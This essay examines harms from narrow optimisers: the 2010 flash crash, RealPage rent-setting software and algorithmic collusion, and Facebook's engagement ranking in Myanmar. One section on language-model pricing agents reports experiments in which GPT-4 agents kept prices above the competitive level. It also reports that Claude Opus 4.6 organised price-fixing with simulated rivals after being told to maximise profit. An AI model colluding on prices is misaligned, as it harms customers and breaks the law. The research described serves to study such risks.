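Worries about Greek government debt had been lowering prices all day, and buyers were already scarce when the program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. At first, other traders bought what it sold. Some were arbitrageurs, who buy something in one market and sell its equivalent at a higher price in another. They bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

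Others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and try to hold very little. By 2:41 they had bought about as much as they were willing to hold and began to sell, often to one another, which the CFTC and SEC compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

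The selling program counted all of this as volume. A contract that passes through five firms in a minute adds five to the count, even though no new buyer wants to keep it. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, and sold faster.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose trading unrelated to the program comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the next minute, counting the original sale. Total volume V then settles where V = 10,000 + 0.09kV, or V = 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09k). If k is 1, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If k is 5, it sells about 1,640, and if k is 10, it sells 9,000. Above about 11, the volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts. A rule that looks safe in a normal market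 can therefore be dangerous when fast traders are passing contracts around.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen almost 5% in three and a half minutes. Offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading restarted, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

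Many individual shares were still falling. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in the seven seconds before 2:47:54. One cent was a "stub quote", a price that a dealer posts to satisfy a rule requiring dealers to offer to buy, without expecting anyone to accept it. Once all the serious buyers had withdrawn, only stub quotes remained, and automatic orders to sell at any price were filled at them. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but the rest fell further. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 1,000 points from the previous day.

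### What caused it

CNNMoney (2010) attributed the crash to a trading program in its headline, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and cited the nervous market and the shortage of buyers as well as the sell order.

There is good reason to doubt that the program alone was enough to cause the crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was collapsing and the other 40,000 after the pause, when the price was mostly recovering. The CME also objected that the order was a small part of the day's trading, and the CFTC and SEC noted that this seller and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. The crash seems to have depended on how fast the program sold and on how few traders were willing to hold what it was selling at the time.

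Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records of every E-mini trade to measure how few contracts the fast traders could hold. The 16 high-frequency accounts they identified, out of more than 15,000 accounts, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted.

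The paper's main finding is that the high-frequency traders' behaviour didn't change. The relationship between prices and their holdings was the same during the crash as on the three days before it, and their share of the day's trading fell from 34% to 29%. But their usual behaviour included getting rid of contracts quickly, and just before the pause they sold about 2,000 that they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues were more critical, writing that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of everyone else. It is prudent for a firm to limit its holdings, but when all the fast firms do so at once, the market loses its quickest buyers.

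Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down, for which Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence. A large seller in Chicago normally benefits from buyers of shares in New York, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. If the arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller has only the local buyers, and each sale moves the price much further. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Menkveld and Yueshen report that prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. The selling program could still be partly responsible under this explanation, since its formula also ignored whether the link to other buyers was working.

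In April 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Sarao had placed huge sell orders slightly above the market price, and the government alleged that the false impression of heavy selling contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

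Sarao's guilt doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the queue of waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. They found a heavy imbalance towards selling in the hour before the crash, as the government claimed, but only at prices far from the current one, where imbalances had almost no relationship with later price movements. They judged Sarao an unlikely cause and found the regulators' account consistent with the data, but they could not rule out that some firm's program was watching those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

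They couldn't rule it out because outsiders have never seen the code of the programs that traded that day. The exchanges recorded what each account did, but not why. After six years of work on an almost complete record of orders, the cause was still in dispute, even though software leaves better evidence than a human crowd. In the regulators' explanation, which is the best supported, several simple rules interacted in a thin market, and none of them would have been disastrous alone.

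### Correction in seconds, hours and years

The CME's safeguard is a type of circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. It triggers when the latest trade would set off a chain of automatic sell orders large enough to move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The pause gives buyers time to arrive, and it breaks the loop because the volume count stops growing. The market then reopens with an auction, which matches all the waiting orders at one price.

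Most accounts credit the pause with ending the fall. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because they found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned when the labels showed that the reports were late. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient to end the fall.

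Shares had no equivalent protection. The existing market-wide halt required the Dow to fall 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. a 10% fall was no longer enough to trigger it. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the shares it listed, but traders could send orders to other exchanges that had not slowed. Regulators heard opposite opinions on whether the slowdown had helped.

The exchanges therefore had to undo the worst share trades afterwards, cancelling 20,761 trades in 326 securities. They used a cutoff of 60% above or below the 2:40 price, whereas the cutoff for ordinary mistakes involving one or two securities is usually 10% to 20%. About 70% of the 326 securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share.

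In June 2010, a month after the crash, exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes. In 2013 exchanges started to replace the single-share pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large shares the band is 5% either way during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

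The new halts caused problems on 24 August 2015. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, the Dow dropped by more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening, and the system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, they couldn't tell what the funds were worth or hedge the risk of buying them, so they withdrew, and some funds fell far more than the shares they owned. If a fund reopened too low, its new price band was set around that price, so it could hit the upper limit and halt again as it recovered.

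Each halt itself followed a narrow rule based on the price of one security, regardless of whether anyone needed that security to price another. Exchanges later changed how halted securities reopen. This correction also worked, but it came only after the first set of corrections had helped cause a second failure.

### Trading programs that learn

The programs of 2010 followed formulas that people had written. Newer systems can learn their strategies from data, and regulators worry that systems with similar training will make similar trades. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said that a system might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee did not claim that AI had already caused a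 crash.

Some experimental evidence points the other way. In a 2025 working paper for the US Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave large language models a classic laboratory test of herding, in which each trader has some private information and can also see what others have done. The models followed the crowd less than people do, but they could be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice. The test also left out the feature that mattered most in 2010, when fast traders could not hold any more of what others were selling.

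Regulators may find it hard to tell which result applies to real markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Regulators can see that trades resemble one another, but often cannot tell whether they came from the same model or supplier.

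### What could be undone

The crash erased hundreds of billions of dollars of market value, but little of the damage lasted. Accenture had the same staff and clients at one cent a share as it had at $40, so its price could recover once buyers returned. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, which could halt all trading in it. Exchanges had also recorded both sides of every trade, so they could identify the worst trades and cancel them.

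Many bad trades stood because their prices were not low enough for cancellation. According to the CFTC and SEC, these included around 8,000 trades in exchange-traded funds at between 20% and 60% below the 2:40 price. Most of the sellers' losses were transfers, since the buyers made corresponding gains, but they were still real losses for the sellers, such as a saver whose automatic order sold a fund at half its value.

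The timing was also fortunate. If prices had reached their lowest point at the four o'clock close, funds would have used those prices to value their holdings, and brokers could have demanded more collateral from customers overnight. Some of those customers might have had to sell or gone bankrupt before the market recovered, and cancelling trades afterwards would not easily have reversed the bankruptcies.

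## Rent-setting software and pricing algorithms

RealPage sells software that recommends rents, and American landlords use it for about four million flats. The US government sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software had let rival landlords stop competing on rent. Landlords had by then been using it for more than fifteen years, whereas most share prices recovered from the flash crash within an hour.

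### How the software recommends a rent

RealPage has sold three such products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. According to the Justice Department's amended complaint, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management rely on data that landlords don't publish. Every night they collect lease details from RealPage's clients, including the rent after discounts and the number of people who have visited or applied. For each floor plan in a building, such as its one-bedroom flats, the software then does roughly the following:

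1. It selects similar buildings nearby and uses their signed leases to work out the lowest and highest rents in the group.
2. It forecasts vacancies and applications, and checks whether the building is filling up as expected.
3. If it isn't, or if rents in the similar buildings have moved, the software proposes a change.
4. It estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, and uses this to decide how large the change should be.
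5. Once a manager has entered a rent for the floor plan, it adjusts the figure for each flat's view, amenities and time on the market.

The complaint alleges that the software never recommends a rent below the lowest in the group, but treats the highest as a soft ceiling that it can exceed.

The software's target is the landlord's profit rather than full occupancy. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in October 2022 that one large company had aimed to fill 97% or 98% of its flats before it used YieldStar. With the software it filled 95%, charged more, and took in 3% to 4% more revenue. At Camden, another landlord, tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 after it introduced YieldStar, but revenue grew by 7.4%. The profit target does not include the upheaval for a household that has to move.

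Jeffrey Roper, who helped design YieldStar, told ProPublica that leasing agents showed "way too much empathy" for tenants, which was one reason for setting prices off-site. Managers can still reject a recommendation, but former employees said that landlords adopted up to 90% of them. RealPage replied that its software gives priority to a building's own supply and demand, and that it lowers rents when demand falls.

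### Why the number of users matters

If a landlord follows pricing software's recommendation to charge $50 too much, some tenants will move next door. The recommendation is fairly harmless on its own, and the landlord may even lose money by following it. But if the landlord next door follows a similar recommendation, tenants have fewer cheap places to go, and both landlords can keep the increase.

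The White House Council of Economic Advisers put numbers on this in *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). It used estimates by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim that a 1% rise in one building's rent reduces demand for its flats by 4.79%, but a 1% rise in every building reduces demand by only 1.93%. For a group of landlords acting as one, the council assumed that the figure, ε, falls in a straight line between these values as the group's share of the market, s, grows:

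ε = 4.79 − 2.86s

The most profitable rent p then satisfies (p − c) ÷ p = 1/ε, where c is the cost of supplying one more flat. The less readily tenants leave when the rent goes up, the further the most profitable rent is above cost.

Suppose that flats using a single program rent for $1,800 a month and that the program maximises their landlords' joint profit. The same formulas show how much less each landlord would charge if it priced independently:

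| Share of flats using the program | ε | Extra monthly rent per flat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.50 | $30 |
| 25% | 4.08 | $83 |
| 50% | 3.36 | $202 |

The effect on each flat grows faster than the number of users, so a landlord who makes the same small decision to subscribe when half the city already has the software does far more damage than the first subscriber did. In Belltown, a Seattle neighbourhood, ProPublica found that ten property managers ran 70% of the flats in larger buildings, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.

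This also explains why competition might not correct the price. A landlord gains when its rivals charge too much. According to the Justice Department's complaint, several landlords wanted their competitors to use the software. Roper described landlords who charged less as the problem, saying, "If you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system."

The table assumes full coordination between users, which is exactly the point in dispute.

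### What the software cost renters

Using this method, the council estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that coordination cost tenants in affected flats an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council called this a lower bound, because when landlords who use the software raise rents, those who don't can charge more too.

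Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reported RealPage's complaint that the council had never contacted it. A more serious weakness is that the council relied on earlier research for evidence that landlords were coordinating, and didn't test this itself. The council also accepts in its appendix that if landlords would have coordinated without the software, the cost shouldn't be attributed to the software.

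A newer version of that research, Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), uses rents and occupancy in American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, together with records of which management companies had adopted which software. During the recession after 2008, managers using the software cut rents and filled more flats than managers of similar buildings without it. Once the economy recovered, they charged more and had more empty flats. The software therefore helps landlords respond to the market, as RealPage claims, and tenants sometimes benefit.

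Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether the observed rents better fitted landlords maximising their individual profits or their joint profit. Before the 2017 merger, rents fitted joint profit maximisation better among YieldStar's users and, separately, among LRO's users. The study found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups, although their buildings competed in the same cities. A general housing boom would not easily explain this pattern, because it would have affected both groups.

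The estimated effect was about $25 per flat per month in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives the yearly figure as $1.5 billion. If the merged company had coordinated all its customers, the estimated effect would have been $53 per flat.

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at roughly 1.5% of rent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They attribute the gap to a shortage of empty apartments. When nearby buildings are full, they can't take a landlord's unhappy tenants at any price, so coordinating with them adds little to rents. About 94% of American apartments were occupied in early 2026. Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing occupancy data could lower rents, because a landlord who knows that the building next door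 has empty apartments will cut prices to compete with it. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, and their results come mainly from a model, but the point about full buildings seems sound.

Most of this evidence is consistent with an effect of 1% to 4%. The lower end has better support because Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination, whereas the council assumed it.

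If the software did coordinate rents, nobody outside the company knows how. RealPage might have programmed it to maximise joint profit, but Calder-Wang and Kim point out that a statistical error could have had the same effect. Landlords tend to raise rents when demand is strong, so in a naive analysis, higher rents appear to drive away few tenants. Software that underestimates how many tenants will leave recommends rents that are too high. A landlord making that mistake alone would lose tenants to its neighbours, but thousands of landlords using the same software could make the mistake together and profit.

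The economist Joseph Harrington argues that a software supplier has good reason to recommend competitive prices, since inflated prices could put off new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices might help the supplier keep its existing customers, because the software becomes more profitable for them as others join.

### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

RealPage's users shared a supplier, but Emilio Calvano and three co-authors tested whether separate programs could reach high prices on their own in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their main experiment, two programs sold similar products in a simulated market, and each chose one of 15 prices in every round. The programs couldn't communicate, and their instructions contained nothing about collusion or how the market worked.

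The programs used a simple method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with a score for every price it could charge, given the two prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α controls how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ, which was 0.95, controls how much future profit counts. Both programs first chose prices mostly at random, then gradually moved towards those with the highest scores. Because the formula includes the next round, a price cut that wins customers now can get a low score if the rival usually cuts its price in response.

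Calvano and his co-authors measured the outcome as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

In this formula, π is the average profit, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if both sellers acted as a monopoly. If sellers would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a monopoly, programs that earn 140 have a Δ of 0.8. In the experiments, Δ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, so adding sellers moved prices closer to the competitive level but not all the way down to it.

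High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to the old level over several rounds. The program that made the first cut usually lost more than it gained. Both programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels deter their members from doing it.

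The main doubt is whether pricing programs could learn to collude quickly enough in real markets. In a typical experiment the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, as Calvano and his co-authors suggested, but the programs would then meet unfamiliar rivals in the real market. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) and found that collusion consistently broke down when programs faced rivals they hadn't trained with. It survived only if they restricted the strategies the programs could use. Doane and colleagues cite further work by Arnoud den Boer and others, and conclude that learned collusion requires unusually similar programs that interact much faster than real businesses do.

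### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and react to rivals faster.

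Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not rise if only one adopted it. Doane and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 28% if both did. That is a percentage of the margin, not the price, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would rise by a little over 2 cents.

The comparison between one adopter and two matters because software that merely improved a station's forecasts should also have helped a station that adopted alone. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit gradual learning. But even at ten price changes a day, Calvano's programs would have needed more than 230 years to learn. Either commercial software learns far more efficiently, or something else raised the margins, such as a shared supplier. Assad and her co-authors couldn't tell which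 because they could not inspect the code.

### Language models as pricing agents

Large language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how to set prices, because they have already been trained on a great deal of writing about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. In each round, the model received past prices, sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself, and chose a new price. The researchers told it to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

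Pairs of these agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. When the agents were also told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, they set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents often gave the risk of a price war as a reason not to cut prices.

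According to Doane and colleagues, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Jussi Keppo and colleagues, 2026) found that coordination between AI agents broke down when they differed modestly in patience, data access or software. Real firms differ in all of these. However, in February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised price-fixing with its rivals in a simulated vending-machine business, after being told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

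A language model can explain why price-fixing harms customers and why it is illegal. If prices were high because the software lacked this knowledge, these agents should have set much lower prices than a program using a table of 3,375 scores. The results were similar because the agents were told to pursue only profit, and the scores in the table were also based only on profit. The effect of wording also suggests that a model's knowledge of other people's interests could restrain it if a firm told it to consider them, but a firm that benefits from high prices has little reason to do so.

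### From a news story to a settlement

Regulators had already dealt with a similar system in the airline industry. ProPublica reported that eight airlines had settled a price-fixing case over a shared system for exchanging fares, which the Justice Department thought had cost travellers more than a billion dollars between 1988 and 1992. Roper had worked on pricing at one of those airlines. In 2017 the department reviewed and allowed RealPage's purchase of LRO, its main competitor.

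After ProPublica's story, renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 and early 2023, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024 and added six property managers to the case on 7 January 2025.

The law treats an open agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself. The judge in the renters' case decided that the landlords' arrangement was not a straightforward agreement of this kind. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that this was because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and could reject the recommendations. These facts, which make each landlord's decision look harmless, led the judge to apply the "rule of reason".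 This makes the case against the landlords as a group harder to win, because the renters would have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition overall.

On 24 November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department. Under the terms described in the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and RealPage may not obstruct landlords who want to reject a recommendation. The company paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, a judge approved the settlement in 2026, while North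 Carolina continued its own case.

Opinions differ on whether these terms will change much. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the department to explain how they would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) told landlords that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". Abbott's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) warned that such cases may discourage firms from using software that makes markets more efficient. Competition law can also obstruct cooperation that protects something valuable, as it did when the authorities challenged Brazilian soy traders' pact against deforestation.

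Some legislators went further than the settlement. San Francisco banned this kind of rent-setting software in 2024. Shelterforce (2025) reported that Seattle's council passed a ban in June 2025, with a fine of $7,500 each time a landlord uses such a service to price a flat, and that New York and California then became the first states with bans. RealPage has challenged New York's law on constitutional grounds. *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objected that asking rents had risen over the past year by 7.3% in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco despite the bans. But both cities have severe housing shortages, and these figures don't show what rents would have been without the bans.

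### The lag, and what renters lost

Three years and one month passed between ProPublica's story and RealPage's settlement. At Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $105 million a month, renters overpaid by about $3.9 billion in that time. But the correction lag starts when harm becomes detectable, and they estimate that renters were already paying an extra $13.60 per flat per month in 2009. Measured from then, the lag was about 16 years. Someone with the right data might have found the problem much earlier, but few tenants knew that the software existed. The lag may be even longer, because nobody has yet shown that the settlement lowered rents.

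Renters can, in principle, recover overpaid rent. On 15 October 2026, four years after ProPublica's story, a court approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords, who denied wrongdoing. About $222 million will remain after legal fees and expenses, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The settlements cover rent paid over roughly 85 months. If the overcharge was $105 million a month, it totalled about $8.9 billion, and renters will get back around 2.5% of it. They may recover more, because claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue.

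A refund can't return a family to the neighbourhood or school it left, and nobody can go back and live in a flat that stood empty because a higher rent was more profitable. ProPublica described a Seattle couple who left the city after their rent rose by 33% in a year. Their building's owner had adopted YieldStar, but their previous rent had included a pandemic discount, and no one can say how much of the increase came from the software.

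## Engagement ranking and the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 725,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers, monks and politicians had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, where ranking software decided which posts each user saw first. Because the deaths cannot be reversed, this is the clearest case of irreversible social harm in which a narrow optimiser may have played a part. People who have studied the case still disagree about how large that part was.

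### How a feed ranks posts

Facebook's users have far more posts waiting for them than they will ever read. When someone opens the app, the ranking system gathers posts from their friends, groups and pages, and predicts how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each one. It multiplies each probability, p, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + ...

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The real formula has many more terms, and Facebook often changes it. One of the biggest changes came in January 2018, when the company began to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) explains that ranking already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would now also favour posts that seemed likely to start conversations between friends.

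Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook scored its success with a points system for meaningful interactions, in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30.

Suppose a feed used those points as its weights. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a neighbour's new boat, a 2% chance of choosing an emoji and a 1% chance of commenting, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the chances for a rumour that a minority is plotting an attack are 5%, 6% and 5%, the rumour scores 0.05 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.85. The rumour ranks higher, although the user is less likely to respond to it, because the user is more likely to comment on it and comments carry the most weight.

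This calculation does not include hostility, just as the proxy in the earlier four-attribute example left out diversity and well-being. A comment that calls the rumour a lie adds as many points as one that calls for revenge. In 2018 the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about this effect. One of his site's most successful posts was a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it.

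People then adapted to the ranking. Facebook's researchers wrote in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Data scientists at the company proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook removed the boost for health and civic information in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, would not extend the removal if it significantly reduced interactions. In its defence, the company said publicly that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

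Some corrections had little downside for Facebook. In October 2021 the Washington Post reported that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

The best outside measurement comes from Twitter, now X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed about 800 American users posts from their own ranked feed and posts they would have seen in date order. Of the political posts the ranking chose, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in date order. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. This is fairly strong evidence that engagement ranking favours hostile posts, but the increase is moderate, and hostility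 was already common in date order.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The persecution of the Rohingya is older than Facebook. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) traces it to the military dictatorship of the 1960s, which based citizenship on a list of "national races" that left out the Rohingya. The state expelled many of them in the 1970s and 1990s. In 2012, violence in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, killed at least 192 people and displaced more than 140,000. Politicians and monks had prepared for it with leaflets, rallies and boycotts. The International Crisis Group, a research organisation, thought at the time that too few people were online for the internet to have been decisive.

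SIM cards in Myanmar had cost hundreds of dollars, but in 2014 the price fell to about $1.50, and Facebook was many people's first experience of the internet. By 2018, about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

Facebook received its first serious warning in July 2014. A false rumour that two Muslim tea shop owners had raped a Buddhist employee spread on the site, and the riots that followed in Mandalay killed two people. The authorities tried and failed to reach the company, then blocked Facebook in the city. That year Matt Schissler, an academic working in Myanmar, also warned that filtering algorithms could help strengthen the justifications for mass violence. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) records both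 warnings and notes that Facebook then had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin.

Facebook's response included stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could add to hateful posts. *An Ugly Truth* (2021), by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, reports that the ranking system counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed it to more users. The system could not distinguish a protest from other responses.

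On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what it called "clearance operations" across hundreds of villages. According to the United Nations mission, nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that surveyed the refugees, estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month. The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Fires and bulldozers destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages.

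The mission recommended that prosecutors investigate Myanmar's most senior generals for genocide. Its statements about Facebook became more cautious. In March 2018, as Time reported, its chairman said that social media had played a "determining role". In its final report that August, the mission called the role "significant", described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective", and asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

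Facebook had meanwhile commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR interviewed 60 people there and some Facebook employees. It concluded that a minority of users had used the site to incite violence, but that the link between posts and violence was "not fully understood". Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) dismissed the result as anodyne. Warofka (2018), writing for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, was blunter about moderation, agreeing that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough".

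Amnesty went much further in 2022, concluding that the company's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya, and that the company, by then called Meta, had contributed substantially to their suffering and owed them a remedy. To judge that conclusion, it helps to separate what people posted, what ranking amplified and what moderation missed.

### What people posted

There is very strong evidence that Myanmar's army spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his own page on 1 September 2017 that the country "has no Rohingya race". Other accounts concealed who ran them. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that gathers evidence for prosecutors, analysed 43 Facebook pages that presented themselves as unconnected. Progressive Voice's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) explains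 that the pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, often posted the same material, sometimes within minutes, and had clear ties to the army. Rohingya Vision reports that they published more than 10,000 hateful posts between July and December 2017.

Evidence that the posts caused violence is weaker. The UN mission documented incidents in which violence followed viral posts, and judged the connection "more than circumstantial". Amnesty cites a study of the Rwandan genocide that found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive a radio station's propaganda than in villages that could not. Radio has no ranking algorithm, so the finding supports the idea that propaganda can kill but is not evidence about the effects of software.

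Most of the killing in Myanmar was also done by soldiers acting under orders. The mission found that the army had flown in two divisions and armed local men in the weeks before 25 August, which indicates that its leaders had planned the operation. Because they had orders, the soldiers didn't need propaganda in a news feed to make them go to a village. Propaganda more plausibly affected how brutally they behaved, whether civilians joined in, and how much of the public approved.

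### What ranking amplified

To measure amplification, a researcher would compare how many people saw the hateful posts with how many would have seen them in a feed sorted by date. Nobody has published that comparison for Myanmar in 2017. The mission asked Facebook for country-specific data on the spread of hate speech and regretted that the company couldn't provide it.

The available evidence is indirect. Raymond Serrato, a researcher, examined 15,000 posts in a Facebook group with 55,000 supporters of a Buddhist nationalist movement and found that interactions tripled around 25 August. But people react more during a crisis under any ranking system. Leaked documents about the 2018 change don't settle the question, because the change came after the worst of the violence. They do show how the company thought about a system that already counted comments and shares.

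Amnesty International has one piece of more direct evidence, an internal Facebook document from 2020 about a video featuring Wirathu, an extremist monk whom Facebook had banned. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook's software suggesting it after people had watched another video. After the army seized power in 2021, the campaign group Global Witness opened a new account and liked a page for admirers of the military. Facebook then recommended similar pages, and several of the first five carried material that appeared to break Facebook's rules. Both findings concern recommendations and date from years after 2017, and each rests on a tiny sample.

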